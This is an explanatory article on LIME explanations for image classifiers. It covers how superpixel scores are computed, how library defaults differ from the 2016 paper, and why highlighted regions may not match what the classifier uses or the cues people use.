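# LIME explanations of image classifiers, and whether the highlighted regions match the cues people use

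## What a highlighted region is meant to show

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. It works on many kinds of model, including image classifiers, which score an image for each of a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph and a class, LIME highlights the parts that raised the classifier's score for that class. These may not be the parts a person would use to recognise the object, a question researchers have studied with drawings, eye tracking and recognition tests.

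*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and gave the first example of its use on an image, a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Inception, a neural network that Google had trained to recognise objects, gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, so its top answer was wrong. LIME divided the photograph into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or brightness. For each of the three classes, it produced a picture showing the superpixels that counted in favour of that class, with the rest covered in grey. The visible regions differ between classes. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded from the "electric guitar" picture that the fretboard had caused the mistake. They called the regions "quite natural to humans" and argued that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier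 even when its answer is wrong, because the error looks reasonable.

That argument depends on two claims that can't be established from the picture alone: that the fretboard raised the score for "electric guitar", and that a person could sensibly take the fretboard as a sign of an electric guitar.

### One prediction, one class

Such a picture is called an attribution map. It is based on a contribution score for each region, a number representing the region's effect on the score of one class. The map may show all the scores as a heatmap or only the top few regions. In the guitar example, LIME kept at most ten superpixels per class, and the published pictures show only those with positive scores, so they omit evidence against a class.

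The explanation is also local, meaning that it concerns one prediction and not the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that it match the classifier's behaviour near the image, which for LIME means on copies of the image with some superpixels hidden. They note that a feature can matter near one image and be unimportant overall, or the reverse, so the guitar map does not show how Inception recognises guitars in general. For text, they proposed building a wider view by adding up the importance of each word over many documents. This method does not carry over directly to photographs, because a superpixel in one has no counterpart in the next. They suggested comparing superpixels by features such as colour histograms, but left the idea to future work.

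LIME explains each class separately, so its picture for "electric guitar" shows why that class scored as high as it did. The remark about the fretboard is meant to explain why "electric" beat "acoustic". *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) draws the same distinction, between "Why Husky?" and "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?", and argues that researchers have never settled which kind of question attribution maps are supposed to answer. Suppose that hiding the fretboard lowered "electric guitar" from 0.32 to 0.20 and "acoustic guitar" from 0.24 to 0.12. The fretboard would then be strong evidence for an electric guitar, but it wouldn't explain the mistake, because both scores fell by the same amount. This could happen, since acoustic guitars have fretboards too. Ribeiro and colleagues may still be right about this photograph, but to show it they would have had to compare the fretboard's effect on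 the two classes.

### Hiding parts of the image, or reading the network's internals

LIME is one of several methods that change the input and watch the output. An older one moves a grey patch across the image and records how the score of the correct class changes with the patch's position. LIME hides random sets of superpixels and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Such methods need no access to the inside of the classifier, so LIME can explain any classifier. One drawback is the large number of queries. In 2016, a LIME explanation of one Inception prediction took around ten minutes. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) add a second drawback, that the result is reliable only for the exact regions hidden and the exact way of hiding them.

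The other large family of methods works backwards from the score through the network's layers, usually using gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a value in the network changed slightly. Two of these methods appear repeatedly in comparisons with people.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which weights each grid of feature activations in the network's last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid. Summing the weighted grids and setting negative values to zero gives a coarse heatmap for one class, 14 by 14 cells in some common networks. Software then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image.

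XRAI first scores every pixel by accumulating gradients as the image fades in from a black background and from a white one. It then cuts the image into overlapping segments at several scales and adds them to the map one at a time, each time choosing the segment with the highest total score relative to its area.

Maps from the two families can look alike. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heatmaps were very similar to those made by moving a patch across the image, and took a small fraction of the computation. But methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see. For LIME, the main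 choice is which altered copies of the image count as its neighbourhood; for gradient methods, it may be the blank image from which the computation starts. Two maps that disagree may therefore both be correct answers to slightly different questions, and a map is hard to interpret without its settings.

### Faithfulness and human agreement

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the classifier responds to. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines this for images as marking every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. Human agreement is a separate property, which measures how closely the map matches the regions that people mark, look at or need for the same task. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made a similar distinction for language models between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing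 an explanation is to people. They warned against confusing the two, and considered a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome, because people will believe it.

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without matching the cues people use, and the reverse is also possible. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest sets of pixels that keep a classifier confident when everything else is masked. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels that sufficed for "pizza" at 90% confidence lay mostly on the rim of the plate and on the table. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, one network classified images reduced to 5% of their pixels with 92.5% accuracy, the same as for whole images. Four people who saw these reduced images named the right class 19.2% of the time,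 compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people looking at whole images. A map of those pixels is faithful in one clear sense, since the classifier needs nothing more, but it has almost no agreement with the cues people use. Carter and colleagues conclude that if a classifier relies on patterns that look like nonsense, a faithful explanation from a method like LIME must look like nonsense too.

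Their evidence shows that the plate and table are enough for the classifier to answer "pizza", but it does not prove that the classifier ignores the pizza when it is visible. They also trained new networks on the 5% remnants alone and got equally high accuracy on unseen remnants, which suggests that the pixels carry real information about the class. Some of that information may have come from the selection, though, because the classifier used to select the pixels had access to the whole image.

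In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues took a trained Inception network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until it could no longer recognise anything. They compared the maps that different methods produced for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change and still traced the bird. Adebayo and colleagues note that a simple edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces strikingly similar pictures. Grad-CAM maps did change as the weights were replaced, so the failure does not extend to every method that uses gradients.

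Their comparison did not include LIME, which would probably do better on this test because it computes its scores from the classifier's outputs, and random weights change those outputs. But LIME has a milder form of the same problem. It takes the outlines of its superpixels from the image alone, so a LIME map tends to follow the contours of objects and look orderly even when its scores are poor. A viewer can easily mistake the neat outlines for a sign of accuracy.

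Faithfulness is hard to measure for an image classifier such as Inception, because there is no list of the regions that matter to its "guitar" score. Ribeiro and colleagues had such a list when they tested LIME on text classifiers simple enough that the important words were known in advance. There were at most ten per document, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. For images, researchers instead alter the picture and check whether the score changes as the map implies, but the result depends on which check they use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines two common checks, both originally devised for text. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the highlighted parts remain, and should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the highlighted parts are removed, and should be large. If either the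 fretboard or the body of a guitar is enough to keep the "guitar" score at its full height, a map that marks only the fretboard gets a perfect result for sufficiency. For comprehensiveness it does no better than a map that marks nothing, because the body alone keeps the score up. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two checks can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, and conclude that a choice between them has to depend on what the explanation is for.

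### What "the cues people use" can mean

The human side of the comparison is no simpler, because a human reference map, which marks the regions that matter to people, can record three different things.

One way to identify the cues people use is to ask them to mark the relevant part of an image. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues use maps from an earlier experiment in which 25 participants drew a polygon around the area they considered most relevant for naming a scene. These drawings show what people think is relevant, but people may not know what they rely on.

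A study can also record what people look at. The same participants classified the scenes while a camera followed their eyes, and longer fixations counted for more. Eye tracking doesn't require people to know which cues they use, but it can mislead because people tend to look at the centre of a picture, and conspicuous things attract the eye whether or not they help with the task.

Experimenters can also measure which parts of an image people need, by hiding most of it and testing whether someone can still name the object from what remains. This comes closest to testing whether a region is useful. But as in the pizza example, a region that is enough by itself may not be the one people use when they see the whole image.

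The parts of an image that people rank as most important can differ considerably from the parts that best help them recognise it. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which participants ranked the 50 segments of a scene by their importance for classifying it, and put the pieces of the main object first. A new group then saw the segments appear one at a time. They recognised the scene from fewer segments when these came in an attribution method's order than when they came in the first group's order, probably because the method had included more of the surroundings, which people rely on heavily when they recognise scenes.

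### Four reasons for a mismatch

Most studies comparing attribution maps with human reference maps found low to medium similarity. Müller and colleagues name three possible causes and point out that a similarity score alone cannot distinguish between them. LIME's own limitations are a fourth possible cause.

The classifier may rely on a cue that people do not use. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a well-known case from PASCAL VOC, a collection of Flickr photos, where many horse pictures carried a copyright tag and a classifier used the tag to identify horses. The tag is a spurious cue because it predicts the class in the training images but is not part of the object, like the snow behind the wolves in another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. An unusual cue need not be a bad one. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about pictures,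 includes a sports scene where people attended to the players and the model answered correctly using the surface and lines of the court.

Alternatively, the map may be wrong about the classifier, as the Guided Backpropagation maps of the junco were. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME can fail this way. It fits a linear model to the classifier's scores, and if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

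A third possibility is that the human reference map is wrong. If Zhang's participants left out surroundings that people depend on, an attribution map that correctly includes those surroundings will score badly against the participants' rankings.

Finally, the cue may not be confined to a region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of particular superpixels cannot explain the prediction. Even a map that highlights the right place may not show which feature there mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM heatmap can easily locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat", a label that depends partly on stripes. Similarly, Inception could have responded to the highlighted fretboard's frets, colour or long straight edges, and a person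 who circled the same fretboard could have had any or none of these in mind.

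## How LIME computes a score for each superpixel

LIME takes the classifier's scores on copies of the image with some superpixels hidden, and fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. Each superpixel's coefficient in the formula is its contribution score.

The procedure has two main versions. Ribeiro and colleagues described one in a 2016 paper. Ribeiro's Python library, also called LIME, uses the other by default, and it differs from the paper's version at nearly every step. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the library's defaults mathematically, and the code as of June 2025 matches that description.

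### Dividing the image into superpixels

LIME divides the image into patches once, before it queries the classifier, and uses the same patches in every masked image, so everything inside a patch shares one score. If a dog's ear and the fence behind it fall into the same patch, you can't tell from the scores which of them mattered. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, the photographs had about 60 patches on average.

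The library's default segmentation algorithm is quickshift. It treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and estimates the density of points around each one, counting close points more heavily than distant ones. It then links each pixel to the nearest pixel with a higher density. Pixels whose links lead to the same local peak of density form a superpixel. The links form a tree, and the quickshift implementation in VLFeat, a computer-vision library, obtains superpixels by cutting links longer than a chosen length.

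Quickshift has three main settings. The kernel size determines how far the density estimate reaches, and the maximum distance is the longest link allowed. Raising either one gives fewer patches, according to pydocs' *quickshift*, a reference page for the version in the image-processing library scikit-image. The ratio balances colour against position, and larger values give colour more weight (VLFeat, *Quick shift superpixels*). LIME calls scikit-image's quickshift with a kernel size of 4, a maximum distance of 200 and a ratio of 0.2, whereas scikit-image's defaults are 5, 10 and 1.0. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) points out that none of these settings directly fixes the number or size of the patches. It describes three alternatives to quickshift, which users can pass to LIME instead.

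SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) lets the user ask for a number of patches, k. In an image of N pixels, it places k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), so for 100 patches in an image of 299 by 299 pixels the centres start about 30 pixels apart. It shifts each centre to the point with the weakest edge in the surrounding 3-by-3 block, to avoid starting on an outline. Each pixel then joins the closest centre nearby. Closeness combines the difference in colour, d_c, with the distance in the image, d_s:

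D = √( d_c² + (d_s / S)² · m² )

SLIC moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats the assignment until the centres hardly move. Finally, it attaches stray pixels to a neighbouring patch. The number k controls the size of the patches. A large m makes them compact and similar in size, while a small m lets them follow colour boundaries more closely.

The Felzenszwalb algorithm starts with every pixel as its own segment and merges neighbours to keep differences small within segments and large between adjacent ones. The resulting segments vary widely in size and shape. Implementations have settings that affect the size and number of segments, although Schallner and colleagues say the algorithm offers no direct influence on either. One setting is the scale, and a higher scale tends to produce larger segments. VisuaLIME, a reimplementation of LIME that supports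 all four algorithms, uses a scale of 250 and a minimum segment size of 45 pixels. The example in scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* uses a scale of 100 and a minimum size of 50.

Compact watershed treats a map of edge strength as a landscape in which strong edges are ridges. Water spreads from a set of markers, filling the flat areas first and reaching the ridges last, and each marker produces one patch. In the ordinary watershed algorithm, patches can sprawl across any area without strong edges. The compact version also considers each pixel's distance from its marker, which keeps the patches small and even.

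### Masks, replacements and queries

Suppose the segmentation divides a photograph of a dog into only four patches: head, body, grass and sky. A mask is then a list of four numbers, with 1 for a visible patch and 0 for a hidden one, so (1, 1, 0, 1) describes a copy of the photograph in which only the grass is hidden. By default, the library makes 1,000 masks. The first leaves the photograph unchanged, and in the rest each patch independently has an equal chance of being visible or hidden. Four patches allow only 16 different masks, but 60 patches allow about a billion billion, so LIME tries a tiny fraction of them.

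LIME hides a patch by replacing it with a plain colour. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey, while the library uses the patch's own mean colour unless the user picks another. (A comment in the code gives the default as the mean colour of the image, but the code averages each superpixel separately.) With the mean colour, a patch of fur loses its texture but keeps its general colour. A patch of clear blue sky barely changes, so the classifier's score barely changes. Garreau and Mardaoui note that such a patch can get a score near zero even when it is important for the prediction. The contribution score therefore measures the effect of swapping the original patch for a particular replacement, which may still contain part of the cue.

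LIME then runs the classifier on all 1,000 copies. This step takes most of the computing time, which depends on the classifier's speed and the number of copies but not on the size of the training set. Each run returns a probability for every class, so the same runs can be used to explain several classes. By default, the library explains the five most probable classes and fits a separate formula to each.

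With the default settings, LIME's fitted coefficients are linear in the classifier's probabilities. A patch's score for "electric guitar" minus its score for "acoustic guitar" is therefore exactly the score LIME would give it for the gap between the two probabilities. This difference helps explain why the classifier favored one class over the other. The guitar example in the 2016 paper omits this comparison, which would take one subtraction per patch and no further queries to the classifier. The subtraction isn't exact for the paper's own version of LIME, which may select different patches for the two classes.

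### How much each masked image counts

Since the explanation is meant to describe the classifier near the original image, LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble it. The library measures the difference between a mask and the unmasked image by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. If t is the fraction of patches hidden, the distance is 1 − √(1 − t), and the weight is

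π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 · 0.25²) )

The kernel width, 0.25, determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. When half the patches are hidden, the distance is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. Its square is 0.0858, and dividing by 0.125 gives 0.686, so the weight is exp(−0.686), or about 0.50. The weight is 0.98 when a tenth of the patches are hidden and 0.02 when nine tenths are.

LIME gives lightly masked images more weight, but its coin tosses hardly ever produce one. With 100 patches, the number hidden averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5. About 96% of the copies have between 40 and 60 patches hidden, and their weights run from 0.67 down to 0.34. The chance that a copy has 25 or fewer patches hidden is below one in a million. Weighting therefore lowers the average number of hidden patches only from 50 to about 49. The untouched photograph has the full weight of 1, but this is about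 0.2% of the total, because the thousand copies together weigh about 500.

With the default settings, "local" refers to images in which flat colour has replaced roughly half the patches. A LIME score therefore mostly describes how the classifier responds to a patch when much of the rest of the picture is missing. The classifier's response to the same patch in the complete photograph may differ, and viewers of the map usually have that response in mind.

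In the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues sample differently. They first choose how many patches to draw, with every number equally likely, and then draw the patches at random. If no patch is drawn twice, about one copy in ten has at least 90 of its 100 patches visible, and about as many are almost completely hidden. The weights matter much more here, because they determine how much each of these very different copies counts. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that the weighting makes LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. This argument is weak for the library's defaults, because the weights of typical copies differ by a factor of about two.

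The two versions also measure distance differently. Ribeiro and colleagues used the L2 distance, which for images is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. Hiding a large patch therefore usually moves the copy further from the original than hiding a small one. The library's distance depends only on the number of hidden patches, so a patch that covers a third of the photograph counts the same as one that covers a hundredth.

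### Fitting the formula

Ribeiro and colleagues state the general aim as an optimisation problem. The explanation of an image x is

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the classifier's score for one class, and G is a family of models simple enough for a person to read, such as linear formulas, decision trees or lists of rules. The surrogate model g predicts the classifier's score from a mask. The loss L measures how badly g approximates f on images near x, where πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Without Ω, the best approximation could be a formula with hundreds of terms, too many for a person to understand.

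For images, Ribeiro and colleagues chose linear formulas and a weighted sum of squared errors:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The sum runs over the masked images, where z is a masked image and z′ is its mask. The classifier's score for the masked image is f(z), and the formula's prediction of that score is g(z′). Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones, and the weight reduces the influence of masked images far from the original.

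The paper's Ω is zero if the formula uses at most K patches and infinite otherwise, which makes K a strict limit. Finding the best formula exactly would mean comparing every selection of patches, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 patches out of 100. The paper therefore uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients. Under a strong enough penalty, all the coefficients are zero, and as the penalty weakens, more patches get nonzero coefficients. K-Lasso uses this process to select K patches, then refits their coefficients by least squares without the penalty.

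The library uses ridge regression instead. For n masked images with scores y₁, …, yₙ and masks z₁, …, zₙ, Garreau and Mardaoui write it as choosing the coefficients β that minimise

Σ πᵢ · ( yᵢ − β · zᵢ )² + λ‖β‖²

The product β · zᵢ adds up the coefficients of the visible patches plus a constant, the intercept. The last term penalises large coefficients, with λ = 1 by default. Unlike Lasso, it shrinks coefficients without setting any to exactly zero. Garreau and Mardaoui leave the penalty out of their analysis because the sum over 1,000 images outweighs it when there are only about 100 patches. With weights averaging about 0.5, the penalty shrinks the scores by roughly 1%. Every patch gets a score by default, since the code's limit is 100,000 patches. Users who want a shorter formula can lower the limit, and LIME's reference manual lists several ways to select the patches, including a Lasso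 path like the one in the paper.

### A worked example with four patches

Suppose that the classifier's "dog" score for the four-patch photograph follows a simple rule:

score = 0.1 + 0.5 · head + 0.2 · body · grass

Each name equals 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The head adds 0.5 by itself. The body and the grass together add 0.2, but only if both are visible, perhaps because the training photographs showed dogs standing on lawns. The sky has no effect.

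With so few patches, the formula can be fitted to all 16 masks, which have equal weight here. Each coefficient is then the average score with the patch visible minus the average score with it hidden. The head's averages are 0.65 and 0.15, so its coefficient is 0.5. The grass's are 0.45 and 0.35, so its coefficient is 0.1. The body also gets 0.1, the sky gets 0, and the intercept is 0.05. Each row in the table below represents two masks, one with the sky and one without.

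| Visible patches | Classifier's score | LIME's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| head, body, grass | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| head, body | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| head, grass | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| head | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| body, grass | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| body | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| grass | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| none | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For the full photograph, LIME predicts 0.75 where the classifier gives 0.80. Its linear formula has no term for the joint effect of body and grass, so it splits that effect equally between the two patches. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, would also split it equally here. The grass therefore gets a positive score although it adds nothing on its own.

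The classifier responds to the grass, although a person comparing this map with their own idea of a dog would probably object to it. Hiding the grass in the full photograph lowers the score by 0.2. But the map doesn't show that the grass affects the score only when the body is visible too. Someone who saw the same 0.1 for body and grass could easily conclude that the classifier treats a bare lawn as weak evidence of a dog.

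The scores can also be subtracted from the classifier's output to estimate the effect of removing words or patches, but the estimate can be wrong. An introduction to the method published with the LIME code describes a document to which a text classifier gave a probability of 0.57. Two of its words had scores of 0.14 and 0.12, and removing both brought the probability close to the predicted 0.31. In the dog photograph, subtraction predicts that hiding the grass lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.70, but the true result is 0.60. Subtraction also predicts 0.60 for hiding both the body and the grass, which is correct. The estimate can therefore be right for a group of patches even when it is wrong for each patch alone.

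The default proximity weights change the result slightly. For the 16 masks, they raise the scores of body and grass to about 0.14 each, because copies with most patches visible now count for more, and those copies usually show both body and grass. The prediction for the full photograph rises to 0.78. If body and grass were two patches out of 100, the weights would have little effect and both scores would stay close to 0.10.

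### From scores to a picture

Finally, the library chooses which patches to show. By default, it marks the five with the highest positive scores. If the image has 60 patches, the other 55 are left unmarked, though some may have scores almost as high as the fifth. Users can ask for more patches, or for those that count against the class.

The default threshold for inclusion is zero, so any positive score qualifies. In the worked example, the sky scores exactly 0 and is not highlighted. But a real fit uses a random sample of masks, so a patch with no effect will usually get a small positive or negative score by chance. If only two patches in a photograph matter, the picture will probably still show five, all marked the same way, so they look equally important. Reading the scores as well as the picture avoids this problem.

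The paper's version and the library's defaults differ as follows.

| Step | Ribeiro and colleagues | Library defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | any standard superpixel algorithm | quickshift |
| Visible patches per copy | any number, all equally likely | about half, by coin toss |
| Replacement | grey | mean colour of the patch |
| Distance | L2 distance between images | cosine distance between masks |
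| Weight at distance D | exp(−D² / σ²) | exp(−D² / (2 · 0.25²)) |
| Fit | Lasso selects K patches, then least squares | ridge regression on all patches |
| Picture | positive patches among K = 10 | five highest positive patches |

Other software packages implement LIME with different settings. Xplique makes 150 masked images, measures Euclidean distance and sets the kernel width to 45. OpenXAI's *Lime* makes only 25 masked images, fills hidden regions with zeros and uses Felzenszwalb segmentation. DIANNA's *lime_image* wraps the original library but makes 5,000 masked images and sets the kernel width to 25, a hundred times the library's value. In the library's formula, a width of 25 gives even a completely hidden image a weight of 0.999, so all the masked images count almost equally. The finished picture doesn't show this. If a study reports using "LIME" without giving its settings, readers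 can't tell which of these calculations it ran.

### What a sum of patches cannot express

LIME can't capture strong non-linearity because its formula is linear, and it can't represent cues that no patch contains because the formula's inputs are patches. Ribeiro and colleagues concede both limits.

The interaction between body and grass was only mildly non-linear. Suppose instead that a photograph shows two dogs, and either one is enough to raise the "dog" score from 0.1 to 0.8. Fitting the formula to all the masks with equal weight gives each dog a score of 0.35 and a prediction of 0.975 for the full photograph, well above the true 0.8. The formula also predicts that hiding one dog would lower the score by 0.35, when in fact the score would not change. Photographs often contain this kind of redundancy, because many objects have several parts that are each enough to identify them.

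The library reports how well the formula fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues recommended. Its measure, R², is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the formula reproduces, with 1 for a perfect fit. The two-dog example has an R² of 0.67, which might alert a careful user to the poor fit. The example with the head, body, grass and sky reaches 0.96, although its formula gets the effect of hiding the grass wrong by half. R² also slightly overstates the fit, because the library calculates it on the same masked images it used to fit the formula. With 100 patches and 1,000 images, R² would be about 0.1 even if random numbers replaced the classifier's scores.

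How LIME scores a cue that fills the whole image, such as the sepia tint in the "retro" example, depends on what replaces the masked patches. By default, the library fills each masked patch with its mean colour, which in a sepia image is also sepia, so every masked copy keeps its tint. If the classifier uses only the tint, its score hardly changes from copy to copy, so the intercept accounts for nearly all of that score and the patch scores are close to zero. The picture may still highlight five patches with slightly positive scores.

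Replacing patches with grey removes their tint. If the "retro" score rises with the tinted area, LIME scores each patch in proportion to its size, and the linear formula may fit almost perfectly. LIME would then highlight the largest patches regardless of what they show, and a high R² would give the user no reason to doubt the explanation.

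## What the scores mean mathematically, for LIME and other masking methods

A LIME score depends on the classifier, on LIME's settings and on which 1,000 masks were randomly drawn. Garreau and Mardaoui removed the effect of the draw by calculating what the scores would be with an unlimited number of masked images. They then applied the result to classifiers simple enough that the patches that matter are known in advance. The same mathematics can be used to compare LIME with other methods that hide parts of an image. It also shows that some pairs of classifiers behave in opposite ways but get identical LIME scores.

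### The score with unlimited masked images

As the number of masked images grows, the fitted scores settle at fixed values. Garreau and Mardaoui prove this for LIME without the ridge penalty, and they also derive a number of masked images that is sure to be enough. Take d patches, a kernel width of ν and a classifier with scores between 0 and 1. The list of fitted scores then lies within a distance ε of its limit, with a probability of at least 1 − η, if the number of images n satisfies

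n ≥ 2²¹ · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · ln(8d/η) / ε²

With 60 patches, the default width of 0.25, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the theorem's bound comes to about 3 × 10⁴⁹ masked images, although only about 10¹⁸ different masks of 60 patches exist. The theorem shows that the scores converge, but it gives no useful guarantee for a default run.

The bound is so large partly because the proof has to cover the worst case. The factor e^(4/ν²), about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default width, allows for the case where every masked image has as little weight as a completely hidden one, 0.0003. A typical masked image has a weight of about 0.5. Even without this factor, d⁷ and the constant would push the bound above the number of possible masks. The bound doesn't show that LIME needs this many images, and experiments are needed to measure how much the scores vary from run to run.

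Later theory has not produced a more useful guarantee for LIME. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) derive a bound that contains d⁹, 2^(8d) and e^(8/ν²), and they attribute LIME's instability to its weights. They argue that most masked images get so little weight that the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pulls the scores towards zero. They give a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ to an image with 10 of its 20 patches hidden. But their formula measures distance by the number of hidden patches, while the library uses the cosine distance, which gives the same image a weight of 0.50. Their diagnosis would fit an implementation that combined their distance with a width of 0.25, but it doesn't fit the library's formula.

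In general, the limit for a patch mixes several weighted averages of the classifier's score: over all masks, over the masks that show this patch, and over the masks that show each of the others. It becomes much simpler when the kernel is so wide that all masks have equal weight. The score of patch j is then

βⱼ = 2 · ( E[f | patch j visible] − E[f] )

where E[f] is the classifier's average score over all masks. Each patch is visible in half of the masks, so this equals the difference between the averages with the patch visible and hidden, which gave the head its 0.5 in the four-patch dog photograph.

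Game theorists call this quantity the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of a voter's power. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that LIME with equal weights and no penalty produces exactly the Banzhaf values. At the default width the weights are unequal, but with many patches the typical weights differ so little that the equal-weight formula is a good guide. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) supports this by treating LIME's calculation as a matrix that turns the classifier's scores into patch scores. It finds that at the default width this matrix has norms similar to those of the Banzhaf matrix. The norms measure how strongly a change in the classifier's scores can change the explanation.

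Like the fitted scores, the limit is linear in the classifier. If a classifier averages the probabilities of five networks, each patch's score is the average of its scores for the five. Linearity also means that the explanation of the rule for the dog photograph, 0.1 + 0.5 · head + 0.2 · body · grass, is the sum of the explanations of its three terms. Any rule that depends only on which patches are visible can be written this way, as a constant plus multiples of products of patches, so we can work out how LIME treats all such rules from how it treats a product.

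### A shape detector and a linear model

Garreau and Mardaoui study a product of patches that they call a shape detector. It looks at a fixed set of pixels in a greyscale image and returns 1 if all of them are brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose first that LIME replaces hidden patches with black, so that hiding any part of the shape makes the detector return 0.

If the whole shape lies in one patch, that patch scores 1 and every other patch scores 0, which is the right answer. If the shape spans p patches, the detector fires only when all p are visible. This happens in 1 of every 2^p masks. Among the masks that show one particular patch of the shape, it happens in 1 of every 2^(p−1). With equal weights, each patch of the shape therefore scores

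2 · ( 1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p ) = 1/2^(p−1)

and the rest score 0. Two patches get 1/2 each, three get 1/4 and five get 1/16. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 masked images and the default penalty, and the scores came out close to their predictions.

The amount of the shape that a patch contains does not affect its score. If a single pixel of the shape crosses into the neighbouring patch, both patches score 1/2, even though one contains all the other pixels. If the segmentation had drawn the boundary one pixel further out, that larger portion's patch would have contained the whole shape and scored 1.

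The result changes when the replacement is bright. Suppose a patch contains part of the shape and its mean colour is above the threshold. Replacing the patch with its mean colour leaves the detector on, so the patch scores zero even though the detector uses its pixels. Now suppose that only a dark gap in an otherwise bright patch keeps the detector off in the original image. The mean colour fills the gap, so the detector fires whenever the patch is hidden, and the patch scores −1. LIME would show the patch as strong evidence against the shape, although one more bright pixel in the patch would have completed the shape.

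The second simple classifier is a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value x by a fixed coefficient λ and adds up the results. Here the limit is

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · ( xᵤ − rᵤ )

where the sum runs over the pixels u in patch j, and rᵤ is the value that replaces pixel u when the patch is hidden. This holds for any kernel width. The scores and the intercept add up to the model's output for the original image, so for a linear model LIME's limit is a complete account of the prediction.

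A patch can score zero in this formula because its coefficients are zero or because its pixels already equal the replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrate the second case on another handwritten digit, with coefficients that grow towards the lower right corner. One patch in that corner scored zero, although its coefficients were among the largest in the image, because its pixels were all black and the replacement was also black.

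By default, the library replaces a masked patch with the patch's own mean colour. If all the coefficients in a patch are equal, the pixels above the mean cancel those below it, and the sum is exactly zero however large the coefficients are. For example, if a classifier scored "sea" by adding up the blue in a photograph, every patch of every photograph would get a score of zero with the default settings. With black as the replacement, each patch would score in proportion to the blue it contains. Someone who saw only the default result could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores colour.

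### Occlusion, Shapley values and RISE

Other masking methods also run the classifier on masked copies of the image, but they combine the scores differently. In the formulas below, N is the set of all d patches, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the patches in S are visible.

Occlusion, the older method of moving a grey square across the image, hides one region at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to find out whether a network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. For patches, the score is

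occlusionⱼ = v(N) − v(N without j)

Hiding each patch on its own takes only d + 1 queries for d patches. It shows how the classifier behaves on images very close to the original, which LIME rarely samples because its copies typically have about half their patches hidden. But it doesn't test the effect of hiding two patches together.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of games in which players earn a payoff jointly and then have to divide it. Imagine revealing the patches one by one in random order and crediting each with the change in score at the moment it appears. A patch's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

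φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S with j) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j, and |S| is the number of patches in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before j.

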